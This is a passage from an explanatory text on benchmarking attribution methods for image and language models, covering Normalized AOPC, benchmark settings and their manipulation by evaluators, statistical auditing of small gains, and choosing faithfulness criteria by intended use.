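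Even after normalising, the average score of a random order can differ between models. In the example with pairs, it is 0.33 on the OR model and 0.67 on the AND model, so a score of 0.60 is well above chance on the OR model but below chance on the AND model. Comparing scores across models therefore requires the random-order score as well as the limits.

### Finding the limits

The exact version of NAOPC considers every order in which the regions can be removed. Twelve regions have about 479 million orders but need only 4,096 model runs, one for each combination of missing regions, because the class score depends on which regions are missing and not on the order of their removal. The program can then find the best and worst orders by adding up the stored scores. With 100 regions, there are too many combinations even for this shortcut.

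The approximate version uses beam search, which builds an order one region at a time and, after each step, keeps only the $B$ partial orders with the largest total drop. A second search finds the lower limit by keeping those with the smallest total drop.

A narrow beam can miss regions that matter only in combination. On the OR model with $B = 1$, removing any single input changes nothing, so the search picks its first input arbitrarily. If that input belongs to the pair worth 0.3, the search will remove the other half of the pair next and return an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. The correct map would then get a normalised score of 3.7. A score above 1 always means that the search missed the best order, but a score of 1 or below doesn't guarantee that the search found it. Edin and colleagues recommend doubling $B$ until the limits stop changing.

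The search takes about $B N^2$ runs for $N$ regions. With a beam of $B = 5$, a text of 100 words took about a minute on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and a text of 512 words or word pieces took about ten. Models for AG-News, one of the five datasets, needed a beam of 1,000. For a photograph divided into 576 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a beam of 5 would require about 1.7 million runs. Dividing it into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels reduces this to about 12,000. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so one search per image is enough for all the methods in the benchmark.

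### What normalisation changed for language models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on film and business reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences. They removed words by replacing them with a mask token, a placeholder most of these models have for hidden words. On 339 short reviews, the highest possible AOPC was typically about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but mediocre for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared raw AOPC across models.

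The table gives Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after normalisation. A value of 1 means that nothing changed places.

| Dataset | Models, MoRF | Models, LeRF | Attribution methods, MoRF | Attribution methods, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

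Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods, except in the LeRF results on SNLI. It can't change the order of the methods for a single text and model, but it can change their averages across texts because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores. A τ of 0.81 means that about one pair of methods in ten changed places. Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for comparing methods on one model and one dataset, which seems a reasonable simplification.

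Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as treating words as independent, fit the RoBERTa model less well, but they did not test this.

The argument about limits also applies to image networks, but the size of the effect has to be measured separately for them. A convolutional network has no mask token, so its limits will depend on how the removed pixels are replaced. A search for the largest drop may also find squares where the replacement pixels happen to disrupt the network, as in an adversarial attack. The upper limit would then partly measure the network's fragility, and a faithful map of a fragile network would get a low normalised score.

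Samek and colleagues, who introduced AOPC, had already used it to compare networks. They tracked it while a network trained on CIFAR-10, found that it rose with the network's accuracy, and suggested that it could help assess networks without labelled images. But training usually makes a network more confident, so the class score starts higher and can fall further. AOPC may therefore have risen even if the maps became no more faithful.

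When two networks are tested on the same images and boxes, top-n box share has the same 0-to-1 range and chance level for both. As with the outside-inside ratio, though, a difference between their scores may come from the maps or from how much each network relies on the object.

### One classifier and two sets of scenes

The cleanest test of whether a ranking carries over to another dataset changes only the images. Samek and colleagues came close to this with a scene classifier trained on MIT Places. They tested it on images from that dataset and from SUN397, using only categories the classifier knew. Sensitivity maps did clearly better than a random order on MIT Places, at least in the first steps, but worse than random on SUN397.

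Samek and colleagues attribute this to the difference between SUN397 and the classifier's training images. A gradient describes how small changes to an image would affect the network's output, and training has not shaped the network's response to small changes around unfamiliar images. They argue that LRP and deconvolution maps depend less on this response. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The sensitivity maps were no noisier on SUN397 by the paper's own measure, PNG file size, which averaged 183 kilobytes on both datasets.

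LRP came first on both datasets, but sensitivity maps beat chance on only one of them.

### Eight image datasets

Gevaert and colleagues compared attribution methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. The images were 28 by 28 pixels for MNIST (digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes), 32 by 32 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), and 224 by 224 for ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365. The paper's text mentions 14 attribution methods, but its list contains 17. For each metric, Gevaert and colleagues tested whether a method beat a map of random scores.

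On MNIST, most methods beat random on nearly every metric. On FashionMNIST, with the same image size and the same kind of network, Guided Backpropagation, deconvolution, SmoothGrad and the Grad-CAM family did significantly worse than the other methods.

The effect is clearest in a comparison of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, two closely related methods. DeepLIFT scores pixels by comparing the network's activations on the image with those on a reference image. DeepSHAP averages this over several reference images, so it takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images for almost every metric. The extra computation therefore looks worthwhile on ImageNet but not on MNIST.

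Even the randomisation check's results varied by dataset. XRAI, which combines Integrated Gradients with image segmentation, passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets. Its inventors had tested it only on MNIST.

Moving from MNIST to ImageNet changed the network, the image size and the number of classes together, so these results don't show which of them matters. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, while the CIFAR network was a ResNet20 and the ImageNet network a ResNet18. Results for the three datasets of larger images, which shared an architecture, differed less from one another.

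Impact Coverage, one of the metrics, resembles box overlap. It places an adversarial patch on the image to change the prediction, so the evaluator knows what caused the change, and computes the IoU between the patch and an equal number of top-scored pixels. On the three datasets with large images, coarse maps tended to do best on this test, while finer maps tended to do better on MoRF deletion. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that only a few pixels of the patch may matter, in which case a faithful map could mark just those and get a low IoU. A map that marks any high-contrast area would do well, because adversarial patches usually have strong contrast.

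### LATEC and the case for stable rankings

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a benchmark called LATEC. It tests 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics on ordinary images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space). Each kind of data has three datasets and three networks, one of them a transformer. Not every method works on every network, which leaves 7,560 combinations, 2,700 of them for ordinary images. Each combination uses 50 examples. LATEC has no box scores because they require annotated boxes.

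For images, LATEC uses ImageNet, retinal scans and aerial pictures. Klein and colleagues ranked the methods on each faithfulness metric and averaged the ranks. The table gives some of these averages, and lower is better. Expected Gradients is a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, and raw attention uses a transformer's attention weights directly as the map.

| Method | ImageNet | Retinal scans | Aerial pictures |
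|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSHAP | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Raw attention | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| KernelSHAP | 12 | 15 | 13 |

Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings typically carry over well between datasets if the data are not too different. That holds for the best and worst methods but less well for those in between. The rank correlation over all 17 methods, calculated from the rounded averages, is 0.64 between ImageNet and the aerial pictures but only 0.46 between ImageNet and the retinal scans.

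The settings also differed between datasets, because Klein and colleagues tuned each metric to spread out the scores. For region perturbation, their name for AOPC with square regions, they removed ten 14-by-14-pixel squares on ImageNet (about 4% of the image) and twenty 18-by-18-pixel squares on the aerial pictures (about 13%). Some of the differences in rank may therefore come from the settings rather than the pictures.

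Averaging ranks over metrics hides larger differences. In the combined image results, occlusion ranked third of 17 on region perturbation but 16th on pixel flipping, which removes scattered pixels instead of squares. That is a difference of 13 places, while its average rank over metrics varied only between 8 and 10 across the three datasets. Klein and colleagues attributed its high rank on region perturbation to the similarity between the method and the test.

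LATEC and the study of eight datasets disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found smaller differences among large images than one might expect given how varied the subjects were, and LATEC has no images as small as MNIST's. An ImageNet ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to which methods to try first on other large images, but it isn't enough to choose between two methods with similar scores.

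### Transformers and medical scans

The image part of LATEC also compares two convolutional networks with a vision transformer. Expected Gradients ranked first for faithfulness on both kinds of network. Among the 14 methods that work on both, Grad-CAM fell from third place on the convolutional networks to joint sixth on the transformer, and Grad-CAM++ fell from fourth to eleventh. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.72. Klein and colleagues suggest that the last layers of different networks represent different things, which would affect methods that rely on those layers. LRP needs different propagation rules on a transformer, so it is partly a different method there.

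LATEC's three-dimensional data are small medical scans of adrenal glands, other organs and blood vessels. Grad-CAM's average faithfulness rank worsened from 8.0 on images to 12.8 on these scans. Klein and colleagues attribute this to coarser maps, since the software has to stretch a small grid in three directions. Expected Gradients' rank changed less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The networks used for scans and images also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the third dimension.

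One method's lead over another can also shrink between networks of the same family. In Kakati and Puhan's comparison on VMamba, their method's lead over MambaLRP was much smaller on the larger network, even with the same replacement colour. They compared raw scores, so the smaller gap may only reflect a narrower range of possible values on that network. Normalising the scores by each network's limits would help to show whether the method's advantage really shrank.

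### Scenes, small objects and two-class tasks

AOPC can differ between tasks even if the attribution method and the network work equally well on both. Suppose a picture has ten regions and removing all of them lowers the class score from 1 to 0. If one region contains all the evidence, a perfect map gets an average drop of 1.0 and a random order gets 0.55. If every region contributes a tenth of the evidence, every order gets 0.55, so good and bad maps have the same AOPC.

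Scenes resemble the second case, because a forest or a beach may be recognisable from almost any part of the picture. Samek and colleagues found that attribution methods beat random ordering by much less on MIT Places and SUN397 than on ImageNet, and they attribute this to evidence being spread over the whole scene. The ImageNet tests also used a different network, which may have contributed to the difference. A small lead over random ordering on a scene dataset is therefore not evidence that a method is poor.

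Evidence spread across an image is a bigger problem for box overlap than for AOPC. In a picture of a bedroom, scoring against a box around the bed would penalise a map for marking the window and the lamp, although the network may have used all three. AOPC still tests the map against the network's output, even if it separates methods poorly.

Object size affects both metrics. If a benchmark removes 15% of every image and the object covers 5%, following a perfect map removes the whole object after a third of the steps. If the object covers 60%, most of it is still there at the end. A dataset with larger objects can therefore produce lower AOPCs from equally good maps. For box overlap, larger objects raise the chance level. Very small objects are hard for coarse maps to localize, because a single cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image and may be larger than the whole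 box.

When the class score is a probability, the number of classes affects how far it can fall. Klein and colleagues point out that a two-class network that can no longer recognise anything should give each class about 0.5. A score that starts at 0.95 can then fall by only 0.45, while with 1,000 classes it can fall by nearly 0.95. Raw AOPCs from the two tasks are therefore not comparable. In practice, a damaged image may make a network confident in one class, so the evaluator should check where the curve ends instead of assuming 0.5.

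Medical tasks often include a class for healthy cases. If a network classifies a scan as healthy because it detects no lesion, the score for that class may stay high regardless of the order in which regions are removed. AOPC will then be close to zero for every map, and bounding-box overlap can't be measured because there is no lesion to box. Results for healthy and diseased scans should be reported separately, since an average over both would mostly reflect how many healthy scans the dataset contains.

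### Object detectors and segmentation models

An object detector returns a list of detections instead of one label for the image. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) describes each detection as a box, a probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each class. The detector proposes many boxes, then discards those that have low confidence or overlap too much with a better one.

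A class score alone can't show whether the model still detects a particular object. If a picture contains two people and the map explains the detection of the one on the left, the "person" score can stay high because of the one on the right. One simple joint score multiplies the confidence of each remaining detection by the IoU between its box and the original box, and takes the highest result.

| What the evaluator covers | Highest confidence for "person" anywhere | Joint score for the left person |
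|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 1.0 × 0.90 = 0.90 |
| The left person's legs | 0.95 | 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 |
| The whole left person | 0.95 | 0 |

The class score never changes because the detector still finds the person on the right. The joint score falls when the detector loses the person on the left or draws that person's box too small. The joint score can replace the class score in the ordinary AOPC formula. The evaluator should compute it before the detector discards weak proposals, because otherwise a small fall in confidence can remove a detection and drop the score to zero.

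Andres and colleagues developed a metric for this purpose, D-Deletion, which extends the deletion test to cover both faithfulness and location. They report that it works well when a scene contains several objects of the same class. They tested it with YOLOv8 detectors on pictures from two robotics workplaces. One dataset has 96 images, only 18 of them for testing, and never shows more than one person and one robot gripper. The evidence that D-Deletion works well with several objects of the same class therefore has to come from the other dataset, which shows the assembly of battery kits.

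Segmentation models label every pixel and give a class score for each one. For AOPC, the evaluator can average the tumour score over the pixels that the model labelled as tumour on the intact scan. That set should stay fixed throughout the run, because an average over only the pixels still labelled as tumour could remain high while the labelled region shrank to a few pixels.

Box overlap is a weak test for detectors and segmentation models because their output already contains a location. A map that fills the detector's own box with a constant value overlaps perfectly with that box, and a copy of a segmentation model's output overlaps perfectly with its mask. Neither map explains how the model found the object. Both belong among the reference maps for these tasks, but no attribution method can score higher than they do.

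## Setting up and auditing a benchmark

Most faults in a benchmark are easier to prevent than to find afterwards, because a finished table of scores rarely shows how its makers chose the settings. The table below lists the steps of a benchmark in order, with the fault each step catches.

| Step | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim to test | A conclusion that goes beyond the scores |
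| 2. Choose the metric that bears on the claim | A good score for something the user doesn't need |
| 3. Fix the settings in advance | Settings that someone picked because they favour one method |
| 4. Tune on one set of images and test on another | Tuning that works only on the tuning images |
| 5. Include reference maps | Scores that a map can reach without using the network |
| 6. Repeat the test under a second setting | A ranking that depends on one colour or region size |
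| 7. Report per-image results as well as means | An average gain that comes from a few images |

The claim being tested should name the attribution methods, the network, the kind of images and the property being compared. AOPC can test whether SHAP is better than Grad-CAM at ranking the regions of an X-ray by how much their removal lowers the disease score, but testing whether SHAP helps radiologists catch errors requires a study with radiologists. Box overlap directly tests whether maps find the lesion, while a controlled grid test is better for checking that a method assigns no attribution to regions that don't influence the network's output. Comparing two networks requires Normalized AOPC and each network's random-order score. It also helps to state the smallest gain that would matter, since almost any difference becomes statistically significant with enough images.

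For AOPC, the settings to write down are the class score, the region size, the rule for ranking regions (including signs and ties), the number of steps and the replacement rule. For box overlap, they are the formula, the treatment of negative scores, any rescaling or threshold, and the largest box allowed. Both metrics need a rule for excluding images. If the evaluator publishes a dated list of these settings before the main run, others can check that the list came first.

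### Choosing settings to suit the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* what an evaluator can do without such a list. They compared LRP, gradient saliency and KernelSHAP on four image datasets, using 18 combinations of settings: three region sizes, three replacement rules (two kinds of noise and a blur), and maps with or without normalisation. All the settings were based on common choices in published work. Half of the combinations are probably duplicates, because normalising a map doesn't usually change the order of its pixels.

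The score is the area under the class-score curve, so lower is better. On MNIST, switching the perturbation from uniform noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first. LRP's score improved from 25.19 to 19.31, while saliency's worsened from 20.23 to 22.96 and KernelSHAP's from 23.94 to 24.87.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for the settings that most favoured one chosen method over the other two. The table gives the results for 500 images from PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays.

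| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen for LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen for saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen for KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method came first under the settings chosen for it. The choice of settings mattered less on ImageNet, where saliency came first in all four cases, but it could still shrink saliency's lead over KernelSHAP from about 3% to 0.6%.

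They also looked for the settings that gave a single method its best score, regardless of the others. LRP's score on MNIST improved from 25.20 to 7.86, but the change in settings may account for much of this. The scores are so large that the software probably adds up the class scores without dividing by the number of steps. If so, larger regions mean fewer steps and a smaller total, whatever the map. The table above doesn't have this problem, because the methods in each row share the same settings.

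As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages each attribution method's rank over every combination of settings, so that no single combination decides the result. But the evaluator still chooses which combinations to include, and a poor replacement rule gets the same weight as a good one. The Mean Resilience Rank also takes a lot of computation, and it depends on which attribution methods are compared.

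A mean rank can also hide disagreement between settings. On ImageNet, saliency ranked first under the starting settings and all three chosen ones, yet it had the worst mean rank of the three methods. It must have ranked badly under many of the remaining settings, which readers can see only if the separate rankings are reported.

Wickstrøm and colleagues consider localisation metrics harder to manipulate because most have at most one setting. That is true of any one formula, but an evaluator can also change the ranking by switching formulas. In the 100-pixel example, switching from energy share to top-n box share reversed the order of two maps.

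Someone can also leave the settings alone and fit the maps to the metric. At the extreme, a program can use the beam search from Normalized AOPC to find a removal order with large drops, then turn that order into a map. With 49 regions and a beam of one, this takes at most 1,225 runs of the network. The map will usually beat every ordinary attribution method on AOPC with the same regions and replacement colour. It may still be a reasonable explanation, but its AOPC isn't independent evidence of that, because the program maximised almost the same quantity. Repeating the test with another replacement rule would show how much of the lead remains.

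### Defaults in Quantus

Many benchmarks get their settings from software. The Python toolkit Quantus includes a region-perturbation metric based on the work of Samek and colleagues. By default, it replaces 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels with black, in MoRF order. Samek and colleagues used squares of 9 by 9 pixels and random values, so running the metric with its defaults does not repeat their test.

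The defaults don't suit every dataset either. A hundred squares cover about 13% of a 224×224-pixel image, but a 32×32 image has room for only 16 without overlap. MNIST images already have a black background, so black squares leave most of the picture unchanged. The alternatives to black include white, the mean, random values and a blur with a default kernel size of 15.

The toolkit's pixel-flipping metric also uses black and removes one feature per step, so fully evaluating one map for a 224 by 224 pixel image could take 50,176 runs of the network. Both metrics use softmax probabilities by default and treat lower scores as better, presumably because they return the remaining class score rather than the drop. A reader who expects AOPC, where higher is better, may rank the maps in reverse.

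Taking absolute values of the attributions can change the result more than these differences in scale. The option is off by default in region perturbation, pixel flipping and Selectivity. Suppose a map gives regions A, B and C attributions of 5, −4 and 1, and the network gives the class a score of 0.70. Removing A lowers the class score to 0.40. With signed attributions, C is removed next, which lowers the score to 0.20. Removing B, which counted against the class, then raises it to 0.30, and the AOPC is 0.30. With absolute values, B is removed second, which raises the score to 0.50, and removing C then lowers it to 0.30, so the AOPC is 0.23.

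The example code in the Quantus documentation turns absolute values on and normalisation off, the opposite of both defaults. Someone who copies the example could therefore get different rankings from someone who leaves the options out, even though both believe they are using the standard settings.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) suggests that the signs of attribution scores can matter a lot for box overlap. Zimmermann and Loho used the toolkit to test occlusion maps, among others, on ImageNet-S. With absolute values on VGG16, the occlusion maps had an energy share of 0.499 on the object masks. With signed values on ResNet18, the share was 0.179, far below the 0.425 of a random map. Yet occlusion maps on ResNet18 hit the object in 73% of pointing-game trials, compared with 44% for random maps. The low energy share probably comes from the negative scores rather than from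 the maps highlighting the wrong place, although the comparison is weaker because the network also changed.

A benchmark's documentation should therefore list all settings and the library version. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.6.0 reworked pixel flipping and several other metrics to process images in batches. That doesn't necessarily change any scores, but someone who can't reproduce a result will want to rule it out as the cause.

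### Tuning images and test images

Zimmermann and Loho propose SplitCAM, an attribution method that rewrites a trained network as the difference between two networks without negative weights. Like many methods, it requires a choice of layer. They used 50 validation images, one per class, to choose the layer, whether to take absolute values, and other settings, then tested the resulting versions on 566 other images. They also chose the layers for several older methods this way.

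This guards against settings that did well on the tuning images by luck. But 50 images is a small sample for choosing among many candidates. If a method hits the object on 90% of images, the standard error with 50 images is about 4 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one layer is better than another.

They also selected some versions for localisation and others for pixel flipping. The table gives some of the VGG16 results, and higher is better in both columns.

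| Map | Pointing game | Pixel flipping, first 20% |
|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, version with the best pointing game | 0.938 | 1.590 |
| SplitCAM, version with the best pixel flipping | 0.836 | 2.404 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.798 | 2.474 |
| Random | 0.458 | 1.585 |

The SplitCAM version that is best at hitting the object does no better than a random map on pixel flipping. A summary that gave only SplitCAM's best score in each column would hide this by combining scores from different versions. The random row makes the problem easy to notice, which is a good reason to print reference maps in the same table as the methods. LayerCAM also beats both versions on pixel flipping. On VGG16, the claim that the new methods improve faithfulness therefore depends on Selectivity, where SplitCAM's best score was 2.727 and LayerCAM's was 2.792 (lower is better).

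Kakati and Puhan used larger sets to compare MambaLIFT and MambaLRP, with 1,000 images for tuning and 1,000 others for testing. They fixed the range of settings and the selection rule in advance, chose the settings on the smaller network and kept them for the larger one. On the smaller network, MambaLIFT scored 4.10 on the tuning images and 4.16 on the test images, and MambaLRP scored 3.85 and 3.88. Neither method scored lower on the test images, so there is no sign of overfitting to the tuning images. Random maps scored 0.01, close to the expected zero.

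They also decided to count two methods as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −0.10 and 0.10. This prevents the common mistake of treating a nonsignificant difference as proof that two methods are equally good.

Their tuning was slightly uneven, though, because they tried 15 combinations of settings for their own method, MambaLIFT, and five for MambaLRP. Using separate test images doesn't correct for this. It also can't reveal that a method suits the metric better than it suits the network, because the tuning and test images are scored with the same metric. MambaLIFT's lead shrank when pixels were replaced with a blur instead of the mean colour, which was only discovered by running the test with both replacements.

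### Auditing a gain of 0.02

Suppose a paper claims that a new method improves AOPC from 0.48 to 0.50 on 1,000 images. The auditor computes the difference between the two methods on each image and finds that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average gain is

$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.006$$

and the 95% confidence interval is $0.02 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0063$, or about 0.008 to 0.032. The average gain on images of this kind is very unlikely to be zero. With only 100 images, the interval would run from −0.019 to 0.059, and the same gain could easily be chance.

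A paired interval for the difference in AOPC requires the difference on each image. If the paper reports only a standard deviation of 0.25 for each method, treating the two sets of scores as independent gives an interval of −0.002 to 0.042, which includes zero. The paired interval is narrower because both methods explain the same images. An image whose class score drops easily raises both AOPCs, and taking the difference removes this shared variation.

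A clear average gain can still mean little for a single image. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of images on which the new method wins is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.02}{0.20}\right) = \Phi(0.1) \approx 0.54$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The new method wins on about 540 images and loses on 460. As with a low Krippendorff's alpha, this matters more to someone relying on a single map than to someone choosing a method for a whole dataset.

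The differences may also not be normally distributed. If the new method gains 0.62 on 100 images and loses about 0.047 on the other 900, the average gain is again 0.02 and the standard deviation again 0.20, so the confidence interval is the same, but the new method wins on only 10% of images. A histogram of the differences would show this, and so would the median, which is negative. The auditor should then look at the 100 images, which may share a class or an object size.

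Kakati and Puhan's result on the larger network resembles the first case. With the mean colour, their method's average lead over MambaLRP was 0.09, and the confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.16 implies a standard deviation of about 1.0. If the differences were normally distributed, their method would win on about 54% of images on the larger network and about 61% on the smaller one. They report that both methods scored above zero on more than 99% of images, but this doesn't show how often one beats the other.

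The audit also has to consider how many settings the authors tried. If two methods are equally good and the authors test 20 independent settings, the chance that at least one 95% interval lies entirely above zero is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40%. Real settings share the same images and are not independent, so the chance is usually lower. The gain in this example is more than three standard errors, which would happen by luck in at least one of 20 settings less than 2% of the time. But the interval measures only the uncertainty from the choice of images. Wickstrøm and colleagues found settings that favour a method for systematic reasons, and more images won't remove that advantage. If the gain is 0.02 when pixels are replaced with the mean colour and −0.01 when they are blurred, any claim of a gain should specify mean-colour replacement.

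Finally, the auditor should compare the gain with the scores of the reference maps. If a random order gets 0.40, the new method has increased the lead over random by a quarter, from 0.08 to 0.10. If an edge detector gets 0.51, neither method's score is high enough to show that it depends on information from the network.

### Justifying the settings by the use

Fixing the settings in advance prevents some abuse, but it doesn't tell the evaluator which settings to fix. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that no general definition can do so. On their view, faithfulness requires an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model, but leaves open what the claim is. They write a faithfulness score for an explanation $e$ of one input as

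$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

The comparisons $\nu$ determine which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original. The assessment $\ell$ determines what counts as a good response from the model, and the aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number.

For AOPC, the comparisons are images with the top-ranked regions removed, the assessment is the drop in class score, and the aggregation is the mean. Insertion also uses the mean, but its comparisons are images that contain only the top-ranked regions, and its assessment is the class score. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The formula applies to one explanation at a time, so a benchmark's designers also have to justify how they average over images.

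Two metrics can disagree even if both work perfectly. Suppose a picture shows two huskies in snow, and the network's class score is 0.90. Having at least one husky contributes 0.60, and the snow contributes 0.30. One explanation marks only the left husky, and another marks only the snow.

| | Left husky | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Class score with only this region left | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Class score with this region removed | 0.90 | 0.60 |

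The left husky is the better explanation if we want the region that was enough to support the prediction. The snow is better if we want the region whose removal would weaken the prediction more, because the second husky makes up for the loss of the first. Shanklin and colleagues, following earlier work on text models, call these two tests sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They prove that the tests can rank explanations in opposite orders, and better measurement would not make them agree here.

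Evaluators then have to choose based on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the applicant's features. A notice should help people understand where they fell short, which favors a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The researchers' procedure allows this, but their own example uses a much stronger applicant.

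The purpose doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4 but have no effect alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. Shanklin and colleagues consider this a flaw in the Shapley ranking but do not propose a replacement rule.

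Their view conflicts with the hope that researchers will eventually find one corrected metric. Such a metric would make papers easier to compare, and some disagreements between benchmarks do come from mistakes worth fixing, such as a reversed sign or ties broken in reading order. But the right correction can depend on the use. If a doctor wants to know what the network would have predicted without the lesion, the right comparison is a realistic scan without it. A grey square approximates that scan poorly, and better inpainting reduces the error. If an engineer wants to know how a classifier will cope with dead pixels that a camera records as black, the right comparison is an image with those pixels black, not inpainted. Shanklin and colleagues say that the choice of what replaces a removed feature may belong to the definition of the target or to its measurement, depending on the setting.

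The argument for choosing by use is therefore stronger than the argument for a single metric, although Shanklin and colleagues support it with one detailed case, about credit rather than images. Someone who has already seen the scores can usually think of a use that justifies the winning settings, so the evaluator should write the justification into the plan, with the settings, before the main run. If the use leaves a choice open, as with the two credit factors, the evaluator can run both versions and publish both rankings.
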